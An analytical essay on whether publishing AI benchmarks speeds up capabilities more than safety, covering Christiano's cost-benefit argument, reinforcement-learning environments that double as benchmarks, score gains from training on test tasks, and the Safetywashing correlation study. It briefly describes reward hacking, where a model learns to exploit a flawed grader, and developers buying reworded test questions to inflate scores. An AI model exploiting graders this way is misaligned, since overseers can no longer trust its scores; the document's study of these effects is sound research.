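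*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program inside a game engine, contains a small test closer to this idea. One group of its tasks, from April, has published reference solutions. Another, from October, has unpublished solutions, although its prompts and checks had been public for longer. For nine pairs of older and newer models from four families, *OpenGameEval* compared the newer model's gains on the two groups. If access to solutions had helped developers, the newer models should have gained more on the April tasks. The comparison found no such difference, but the uncertainty was wide. Because both groups were at least partly public, the test could not measure the whole benchmark's effect on AI.

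### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers tend to create a benchmark when a problem has become interesting and current methods are starting to make progress on it. Scores would therefore often rise after publication even if nobody used the benchmark to improve anything. Every developer also gets access to the benchmark at the same time, so there is no unaffected group of similar companies to compare them with.

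Benchmark scores are hard to interpret. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) describes studies in which OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks released before the model than on later ones, even after researchers adjusted for difficulty. Publication was evidently connected with performance, but the models may simply have seen the tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy in which evaluators let every model practice a task before testing it. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show why a developer built a more capable model.

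Flat scores are ambiguous too. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) lists three possible causes: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or models have reached the highest attainable score. Scores could be flat for most of a benchmark's existence because it attracted no attention, or because it attracted enough to be solved quickly.

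A better experiment would be to build two similar benchmarks, publish one at random and later test new models on both. If models improved more on the published one, its release probably helped. But any broad improvements from the release would raise both scores, and those gains matter most to the safety-versus-capabilities test. The experiment would therefore miss much of the effect on general capabilities, even if it measured the effect on narrow skills well.

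### Christiano's case for sharing the information

Without such measurements, people have had to estimate the balance by argument. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) makes a detailed case for publishing. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR. He had helped start the team, so he was hardly neutral, though he says he supported it because he already thought its work would do much more good than harm.

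Christiano argued for releasing tasks, evaluation frameworks, results and discussions of models' weaknesses. He would even release details of an agent's design that might slightly improve the state of the art, where these are hard to separate from the results. He thinks developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, for instance against theft, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond largely to what AI systems can do, and clear evidence makes a reckless policy harder to defend. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

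He accepted that the same information can speed up AI. People who had underestimated the models may invest more, and better evaluations may help researchers make progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are still 5 to 10 times as large as the harms. At that ratio, if better understanding reduced risk by 20%, the acceleration would increase it by 2% to 4%.

He gave several reasons to think the downsides are small. Many companies were already expanding as fast as they could and running short of chips and trained people, so further enthusiasm would add less and less. People who work with language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform other people. He also thought that recent progress had come from larger and more efficient models and had not depended much on detailed knowledge of their weaknesses. If so, most of the acceleration from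 publishing comes through investment.

Christiano was sceptical that single discoveries matter much, and gave chain-of-thought prompting as an example. He says that people found it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it even earlier. In his view, it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* instead attributes the delay to a small group that knew the technique and didn't publicise it. If Christiano is right, a benchmark that prompts someone to make such a discovery probably brings it forward by only a short time.

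### The value of a day now and a day later

Christiano's other reason is the overhang argument he had made about RLHF, applied to agents. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and far less on agents. He expected investment in agents to rise sharply at some point and cause a burst of progress, and earlier work on agents would leave fewer easy improvements for that burst. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

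He also thought that a day would be worth more later, when researchers could study powerful systems directly and governments would take the risks more seriously. For technical research, he guessed that a later day would be about twice as valuable, and often much more.

Suppose that a day of acceleration now gives back r days later, and that each later day is worth v present days. The net gain, in present days, is rv − 1. With Christiano's central guesses it is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the loss and the gain cancel, even though powerful AI arrives half a day sooner overall. The result changes considerably within the range he allows:

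| Days given back later | Later days worth the same | Later days worth 2× | Later days worth 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano thought the trade would probably be positive, because he expected the value of time for policy work to double several more times. But he was still ambivalent about speeding up agents, and strongly discouraged people from doing it as a way to improve safety.

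The half-day estimate applies to agents and can't hold for every kind of progress. Speeding up everything by one day brings the outcome one day closer, so the average given back across all kinds must be zero. Christiano thought software was above this average and improvements in computing hardware were well below it. For hardware, r would be negative, meaning that a day gained now leads to further acceleration later. The net acceleration from a benchmark that attracts investment therefore depends on whether the money goes into better agents or more chip factories.

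Christiano knew of the opposing view that acceleration builds momentum and leads to more acceleration. He thought both theory and the previous decade of AI counted against it, but he acknowledged that the issue was not simple.

### What has changed since 2023

Progress on agents has since become faster. Grady and Huang described time horizons as doubling about every seven months. Later in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put their growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. One wouldn't expect this speedup if early investment had used up most of the easy improvements. It doesn't refute Christiano, because growth might have been faster still if companies had neglected agents for longer and then invested all at once. But it makes his confidence about the previous decade less useful as a guide to this one.

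AI systems that speed up AI research would be a bigger problem for the half-day estimate. The same post calculates that, at the current pace, models in early 2028 would have time horizons of about six months. It estimates that this would let AI companies do research about twice as fast, after which capabilities would rise faster. METR published work in July and August 2026 on the economics of this feedback and on whether discoveries have already sped up in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms.

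Christiano thought that if AI systems did much of the research, later time would become more valuable but also harder to get back, and that the two effects would cancel. They can cancel if r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while v rises from 2 to 4, since their product stays at 1. They don't cancel if the feedback is strong enough to make r negative. If r is −0.1 and v is 4, the net result is −1.4 days, and a higher v would make it worse.

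One of his reasons for welcoming better agents has also weakened. He expected developers to build agents from separate language-model steps that people could read and understand, and he contrasted this with training a whole system to achieve a result. Since then, much of the improvement in time horizons has come from larger-scale reinforcement learning, which is closer to the kind of training that worried him.

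The benefits of publishing may also have changed. Christiano expected information to matter most in the few years after 2023, when people were most likely to be caught by surprise. *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that so many people now use AI every day that the public already has a fairly good idea of what it can do, although their impressions may be about six months out of date. The essay's main exception is governments. It accepts that evidence like METR's seems to inform them, and that they may be better aligned with their citizens' interests than companies are. Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 may have been reasonable in 2023, but applying it unchanged to a new benchmark in late 2026 would be unwise.

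### Whether developers need more benchmarks

In an online exchange among safety researchers, one participant asked why anyone regarded capability benchmarks as safety work. Knowing how well models do machine-learning research did not seem very useful to a safety researcher, but it would help a company trying to automate that research see where its models needed to improve. The participant objected less to tests of whether models can help make biological weapons, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their products from doing that and are likely to use the results to make models safer.

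Several people replied that governments need thresholds to restrict AI. Many policymakers doubt that AI will be very important, but might agree in advance to a rule that takes effect if models reach a certain score. One participant suggested asking political staff which result would change their minds. Another doubted the staff could predict this, and someone else thought many evaluations were really meant to persuade people in the technology industry.

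The most direct reply was that AI companies have plenty of their own benchmarks, so another public one would hardly affect their progress but would give everyone else a clearer view of it. The person who made the strongest version of this argument also said that building capability benchmarks was probably not the most effective way to contribute to safety.

TREC's history partly supports the reply. In the early 1990s, search researchers lacked large test collections, and no other organisation was working to provide them. TREC gave researchers something they could not easily have made themselves, which helps explain why so many of them valued it. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when it did not keep up with the amount of data search companies used. Today's major AI companies are more like those search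 companies than like the researchers of 1992.

However, although a company's private tests can show its engineers where a model fails, they don't let customers and investors compare it with a competitor's model, as a public benchmark does. A company may therefore learn nothing new from a public benchmark and still work harder to beat its rivals on it. Another participant said that a benchmark that convinces sceptics AI is powerful may lead them to support regulation, but may also lead them to fund the companies.

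The reply is also weaker for unusual skills. A company with a thousand programming tests will learn little from one more, but it may have no good test of a rarer ability that takes months to measure. Before publishing, a benchmark's creators could ask whether companies already test the skill privately and whether they compete over it in public. The answers would indicate which effects to worry about, though they would not give a ratio of safety to capabilities.

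### If safety benchmarks work, capability benchmarks should too

Safety researchers such as Hendrycks and Mazeika value benchmarks for the effort they attract, which is the same effect that critics of capability benchmarks fear. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, urges people to write evaluations of skills such as defending computer networks, speeding up vaccine development and helping with alignment research. It hopes AI companies will adopt these evaluations as targets, and even suggests selling the companies the tasks for training.

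If a few people can write a benchmark for vaccine development and get an AI company to improve its models at it, a benchmark for automating AI research could presumably have a similar effect. BlueDot Impact recognizes part of this problem and warns people not to present general capabilities as safety. In its example, general skill at Python programming doesn't count as safety, but skill with a particular software library for studying the insides of models does.

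The argument rules out claiming that benchmarks never attract effort, but their effects can differ in size. Suppose a thousand people are working on a commercial skill and ten on a neglected safety problem, and a new benchmark for either one would attract five more people. That would add 0.5% to the commercial work and 50% to the safety work. Someone could therefore consistently believe that a safety benchmark helps a lot and that one more programming benchmark does little harm.

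However, the two benchmarks are unlikely to attract the same number of people. Companies can earn money from better programming and have less to gain from many safety improvements, so a programming benchmark may attract five hundred people where the safety benchmark attracts five. Each benchmark would then add 50% to the number of people in its field. Safety may be neglected because it pays badly, and in that case a benchmark alone won't do much to change where people work.

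Tests of dangerous capabilities are different because a responsible company wants its publicly available model to fail them. Participants in another discussion thought developers would be unlikely to try to raise their models' scores on bioterrorism or cybercrime tests, and were much more worried about tests of automated research. One of them pointed out that this expectation relies on developers being honest, and that companies may still want to improve at ordinary biology and chemistry tasks that aren't specific to weapons.

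Which way companies want the score to move therefore matters more than the benchmark's label. Someone who expects a new benchmark to bring large safety gains and little acceleration should be able to explain why developers would respond more strongly to the safety target. Past neglect of the safety problem is a good explanation if a developer, funder or regulator has a reason to act on the result. Otherwise, even a very good safety benchmark may not change models.

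## When benchmark tasks become training material

A benchmark's effects on incentives, attention and information change models only through how people respond. A developer can also train a model directly on the benchmark's tasks, as researchers did with the pictures in CIFAR-10. Developers of language models can now do this with many more kinds of benchmark, because reinforcement learning needs little more than a task and a way to score attempts at it.

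### How a model learns from graded tasks

Training software gives the model tools and a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. The model attempts the task, usually many times. A grader scores each attempt, for instance by running automatic checks on the repaired program. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with another task.

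One such algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 2/64, or about 0.03. In a simple version of the calculation, each success counts for 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 and each failure for −0.03, so the update strongly favours what the model did in the two successes. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

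An evaluator can use the same task, tools and grader but stop after the score. Only the weight update turns the test into training.

### One environment, several uses

Software companies now build their tools around this overlap. NVIDIA's *Benchmarks*, a documentation page for its NeMo Gym training software, states that "All environments can be used for training" and defines a benchmark as an evaluation setup added to an environment. For example, the program that grades a large set of mathematics training problems also grades AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. To make the benchmark, NVIDIA adds a short file that specifies the AIME problems, how to prepare them and that each should be repeated 32 times. *Customizing Benchmarks*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' training software, likewise shows the same environment code supplying the reward in training and the score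 in testing.

NVIDIA lists more than 100 environments and marks the ones that have a benchmark version. Several of those concern safety, including ones where a model must resist prompts meant to bypass its safeguards or ignore malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. A developer could use them to make a model safer. The list also includes games from Jericho, the collection that overlaps with *Jiminy Cricket*.

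For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. They found that developers mainly use the same environments to train models by reinforcement learning, to benchmark them, and to collect successful attempts for a model to imitate. An employee at one startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Prime Intellect, which pays people to contribute environments, has offered bounties for versions of prominent benchmarks.

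*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an article from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, calls a good benchmark and a good training environment "roughly equivalent". They differ mainly in how much a flawed grader matters. If a benchmark's grader occasionally accepts a wrong answer, the scores become slightly less accurate. During training, however, a model that happens to find the flaw is rewarded and learns to exploit it again. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. A benchmark may therefore need considerable repair before a developer can safely train on it.

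### How much practice raises a score

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test data, which researchers regard as cheating, from training on the test task. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a test demands, for instance by adding practice questions in the same format to the training data. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

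Researchers evaluated 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterward, the newer models led by only half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

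The researchers also created such a lead deliberately, by giving extra practice to some copies of the older models and not to others. The practised copies gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The practice material came from elsewhere, so memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. On two other tests, the newer models had no clear lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

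Developers could presumably gain even more by practising on the test itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much more. Many benchmarks come with a training set for practice and a separate test set for scoring. They applied GRPO to one copy of a model using the training set and to another using the test set, then scored both on the test set. These are the results, in per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family:

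| Benchmark | Before training | After practice on the training set | After practice on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Chen and colleagues divide the difference between the last two columns by the last. For GSM8K, using the unrounded scores, this gives (91.87 − 91.72)/91.87, or 0.16%. They conclude that these test sets are no longer much help in telling whether a model has learned anything general. The result also means that hiding a benchmark's test questions does little to prevent higher scores if similar practice questions are public.

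How much the choice of questions matters depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate worked solutions to the MATH training questions, it scored 42.0%, compared with 64.2% when they trained it to imitate answers to the test questions. Both scores were below the 68.8% it got before this training. Reinforcement learning gave nearly the same result with either set of questions. Companies mostly buy environments for this method.

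Models can still be trained for a test whose questions change every day, though it is harder. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public submit prompts and vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on material that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They then compared each version with a rival model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with another model judging the answers. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%.

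Training on past Arena prompts helps partly because users repeat them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena and had complained about how the organisers treated them, but the training experiment doesn't depend on that complaint.

### Whether the gains reach other work

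Singh and colleagues used MMLU to check whether training on Arena data also helped with other tasks. Accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% in the second version and 65.9% in the third. They concluded that the Arena gains were highly specific.

One multiple-choice exam, MMLU, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The Arena data replaced other training material, including mathematics and code, which could explain the small drop. MMLU also wouldn't show an improvement in answering open-ended requests, just as public benchmarks didn't show the improvement from RLHF, so some of the Arena gain may have come from the model being more helpful.

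To find how different a problem must be before training stops helping, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of other problems, which software had sorted by how much their wording and subject differed from the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 7.25 points on the closest group, 5 points on the middle one and 1.25 points on the next, and did 2.5 points worse than before on the most distant. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss is about two problems and may be chance. The steady decline across the groups is better evidence that training helped mostly on problems similar to the training set.

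Memorisation produces even narrower gains. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* pretrained small models on text that included copies of the MATH test. The models' scores on MATH rose, but through superficial memorisation. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about today's models.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* applies the practice remedy to models trained to reason about mathematics. In the published results, these models beat the 7-billion-parameter model they were built from by an average of 27 points. After all the models, including the original, were given practice on the benchmark, the gap almost disappeared, so the original evidently had most of the ability already. One model, which had been trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

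Bringing out an ability that a model already has can still make the model more useful or more dangerous. Training on many kinds of task also seems to have broader effects than training on one. Barber and Denain trace the recent expansion of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. They quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained across varied environments develop strategies that look to people like reasoning.

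Training on a few hundred tasks from one benchmark will probably raise a model's score on that benchmark much more than its general capabilities. The tasks could matter more in a large and varied collection, but none of these experiments measured how much one benchmark adds to such a collection.

### What 500 public tasks are worth

Market prices give a rough idea of scale. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a benchmark with 500 public tasks would give a developer material worth

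500 × $200 = $100,000 to 500 × $2,000 = $1 million.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The 500 tasks would be worth 0.01% to 0.1% of $1 billion.

Newer figures don't change the scale much. Kan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that leading companies will pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. At $5,000 each, 500 tasks would be worth $2.5 million, or 0.25% of the same budget. But budgets have grown too. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, reports their estimate that AI companies will together spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026.

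Computation costs more than the tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and produces 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, each task would cost $480, or $2,400 if the developer used it in five training runs. Five runs on all 500 tasks would cost $1.2 million. Erdil and colleagues sell training tasks and were arguing that companies should pay more for good ones, but even a much higher figure would be tiny for a large developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

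Measured against these sums, one more coding benchmark is worth little to a company that already buys thousands of similar tasks. But price is a poor guide to what the tasks would do to a model, because it mainly reflects the labour of making them. Kan and colleagues say that Mechanize, the company that published Erdil's argument, pays engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, which is nearly $8,000 in salary per task. A task for a skill that has no training tasks yet would probably teach a model far more than one for a skill that models have already practised thousands of times, even if each took an engineer a week to make.

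The calculation also uses one company's budget, while a public benchmark is available to every developer. Two founders told Barber and Denain that companies pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. Publishing a benchmark gives no developer that advantage over its rivals, but it can improve all their models at once.

Published tasks can also be used as models for new ones. One founder said commercial coding environments had moved on from tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software and automatic tests check the fixes. Someone who understands how 500 such tasks work can build 50,000, and the price of the original 500 doesn't include the value of the idea. Some imitation is meant only to raise scores. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, describes firms selling reworded test questions and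 packs of training data drawn from the same sources as benchmarks.

Errors can make a benchmark worth less than its price. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 tasks found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82. A model trained on those tasks could have learned to satisfy faulty tests.

### Choices that make a benchmark easier or harder to train on

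A benchmark's creators decide whether to publish its tasks and grader. Public tasks with a working automatic grader are the easiest to train on. A single pass through 500 tasks, with 64 attempts at each, produces 32,000 attempts. A program can score these much more cheaply than a panel of human experts can.

Withholding a benchmark's grader or answers does not always prevent developers from training on it. In the experiment with mathematics models, the researchers gave each model one question with its answer. For the rest, they had the model answer each question many times and rewarded the attempts that agreed with its most common answer. In a separate check, they trained models this way on half of a benchmark, and the models did about equally well on the other half. The method suits questions with short answers and would be harder to use on a long report or a piece of software, where few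 attempts match exactly. For those, a developer could instead collect a few good solutions and train the model to imitate them. Barber and Denain report that this is practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

Training on a small number of a benchmark's tasks can raise a model's score on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that a tenth of the MATH training set raised their larger model's score from 68.8% to 73.6%, almost as much as the full set did. On GSM8K, though, a tenth of the training set barely helped, and the model needed at least half to get most of the gain. A small benchmark is less likely to produce a broad improvement, because it gives the model fewer situations to learn from.

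Difficulty matters because the model has to succeed sometimes. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is about 73% when p is 2% and about 6% when p is 0.1%. One interviewee also suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeds in around 70% of its attempts.

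Hard tasks within a model's reach may be especially good for training. Chen and colleagues found that practice on difficult mathematics carried over to easier problems better than the reverse. A benchmark too hard to train on today may become useful for training a year later, after models have improved, so its creators can't determine at release whether it will ever be useful for training.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

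Benchmark creators can keep their tasks private. NVIDIA keeps the 433 turns in its AgentArena test, which come from recorded work with AI agents, out of its own training data and forbids their redistribution. A private test set stops outsiders from copying the questions and makes memorisation much less likely. But as Chen and colleagues' experiment shows, a developer with similar practice material may not need the questions to raise its score.

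Private questions can also leak through testing. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the developer the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. To keep the questions secret, an evaluator needs an agreement that the developer won't store or use them, or a way to run the model somewhere else.

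Keeping a test secret means fewer people can find its mistakes. An outsider can examine a public task from SWE-bench Verified and discover that its checks reject a correct fix. With a private test, the public has to trust the organisation that runs it, which may also sell models or training data, and other laboratories can't reproduce the scores.

Withholding a test's questions also harms careful developers, who need the questions to keep them out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This required the wording of the test items but not the answers, so a benchmark's creators can make such checks possible while keeping the answers private.

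Outsiders can't run these checks on most commercial models, even when the benchmark is public. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that only the developers have the training data, and that most of them publish no figures on how much it overlaps with the tests they report. They want developers to publish these figures. Without them, a benchmark's creators usually can't tell whether a higher score came from training on their tasks.

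A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of tasks with the grader's code, keep the rest private, and let a few independent reviewers inspect everything. Readers could then judge what kind of task the score is based on. Developers could still copy the format, so this protects the score better than it prevents gains in capabilities.

### Testing the effect of training on a benchmark

If a benchmark also works as a training environment, its creators can compare a model before and after training on it, a comparison that was undefined when they only ran the test. They could take a model with downloadable weights, train it on half of the tasks, and measure it on the other half, on separate safety tests, and on several correlates of general capabilities. They should also give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on ordinary tasks, because reinforcement learning might improve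 the first copy whatever the material. This is practical with small models. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on one server with four graphics processors.

Suppose training on a test of resistance to malicious instructions makes the trained copy much harder to fool on unrelated safety tests, but no better than the second copy at programming or mathematics. That would be good evidence that the test's direct effect, if developers train on it, favours safety. If training on a cyberattack benchmark made the trained copy better at breaking into unfamiliar systems, that would be evidence that the benchmark's direct effect works against safety. Its creators could learn this before publication, while they can still withhold the grader or the tasks.

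The comparison works when a benchmark has an automatic grader and enough tasks to divide in two, and the model sometimes succeeds. If the tasks are private, only the people who hold them can run the comparison. It is impractical when experts must judge every attempt or each attempt takes weeks. A result from a small model may also be wrong for a large one, as happened with RLHF. No outside laboratory can reproduce a company's full mixture of training tasks.

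Even a good result only predicts what would happen if somebody trained on the benchmark. One developer may remove public test tasks from its training data so that its scores remain meaningful, while another buys reworded copies to raise its leaderboard rank. The benchmark would then change only the second developer's model.

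## What a benchmark's correlation with capabilities does and does not show

Comparing existing models takes much less time and computation than training a model on half of a benchmark, which also requires an automatic grader. If the more capable models nearly always score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can probably raise the score just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked dozens of benchmarks this way. Hendrycks and Mazeika were on the team, and the method extends their earlier comparison of a safety metric with a correlate of general capabilities.

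Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it does better on a truthfulness benchmark, and announce progress on AI safety. "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" examines which benchmarks make this easy.

### Calculating the correlation

The researchers tested 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and separately 27 base models, which had only been pretrained. They ran each model on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and tests of common sense and medical knowledge. The scores formed a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researchers rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

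They then reduced each row to a single number by principal component analysis. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a point on a sheet of paper. If models that are good at one test tend to be good at the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its capabilities score. With 12 benchmarks the idea is the same, and the score is a weighted sum of the model's 12 rescaled results:

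capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a rescaled result and w is its weight, which is larger for benchmarks whose results correlate more with those of the others. Among the chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

For chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, and for base models 78.3%. The share is higher when the benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another. If every pair of b benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component captures (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5% for chat models, which gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%. With twelve uncorrelated benchmarks measured on a very large number of models, the first component would capture only a twelfth of the variance, or about 8%.

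Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. Four models' ranks differ by one, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 80%. Ren and colleagues call ρ the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

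### Which benchmarks follow capabilities

To decide what counts as high, the team pointed to the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests that measure nearly the same thing and correlate at 81.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Capabilities correlation |
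|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
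| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which people often use to measure alignment, correlated with capabilities about as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with one another. This fits the evidence from RLHF that people prefer answers from smarter models. Hendrycks, one of the researchers, had helped create two of the highly correlated benchmarks, ETHICS and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is a set of difficult photographs, and image classifiers' scores on it correlated at 97.9%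 with their ordinary accuracy.

Tests of moral knowledge correlated strongly with capabilities and tests of moral behaviour correlated negatively, but the team warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. The two halves of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, show that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to its correlation with capabilities. The correlation was −37.3% for the half in which the passage leaves the answer open. It was 76.8% for the other half, which is largely reading comprehension because the passage contains the answer. BBQ includes this second half as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind reported the second half as a safety metric for one of its models.

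The 40% line deserves little weight. A correlation of 40% measured on 26 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 70%. That interval assumes independence, but eight of the 26 models here belong to one family, Qwen 1.5. High and strongly negative correlations are more reliable than those near the line.

Ren and colleagues also concede that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

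### How well the results have held up

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares capability benchmark scores from 421 models and finds that every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 79%. A single capabilities score therefore remains a reasonable summary of current models.

The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It analysed 48 of them, after removing some that no longer distinguished models and others with formatting problems, and compared them by subject. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. The overall findings held for models released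 both before and after October 2024.

They also found a possible reason for the results on BBQ. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning raises the score even if the model is as biased as before.

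Some of the differences between benchmarks come from how people score them. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly even when they covered different subjects. Most of the capability tests in *Safetywashing* have multiple-choice or short answers that a program can check. A safety benchmark with a language model as judge might therefore have a low capabilities correlation partly because of its format. Format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also uses such a judge and has a capabilities correlation of 78.7%.

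A benchmark can have several capabilities correlations, one for each metric it reports. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and decide which are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. F1 correlated at 76% with MMLU scores. Specificity, the share of harmless records the model correctly clears, correlated at only 16%, although both metrics were calculated from the same answers by 20 models. In an earlier test of only nine models, the correlation for specificity was 85%.

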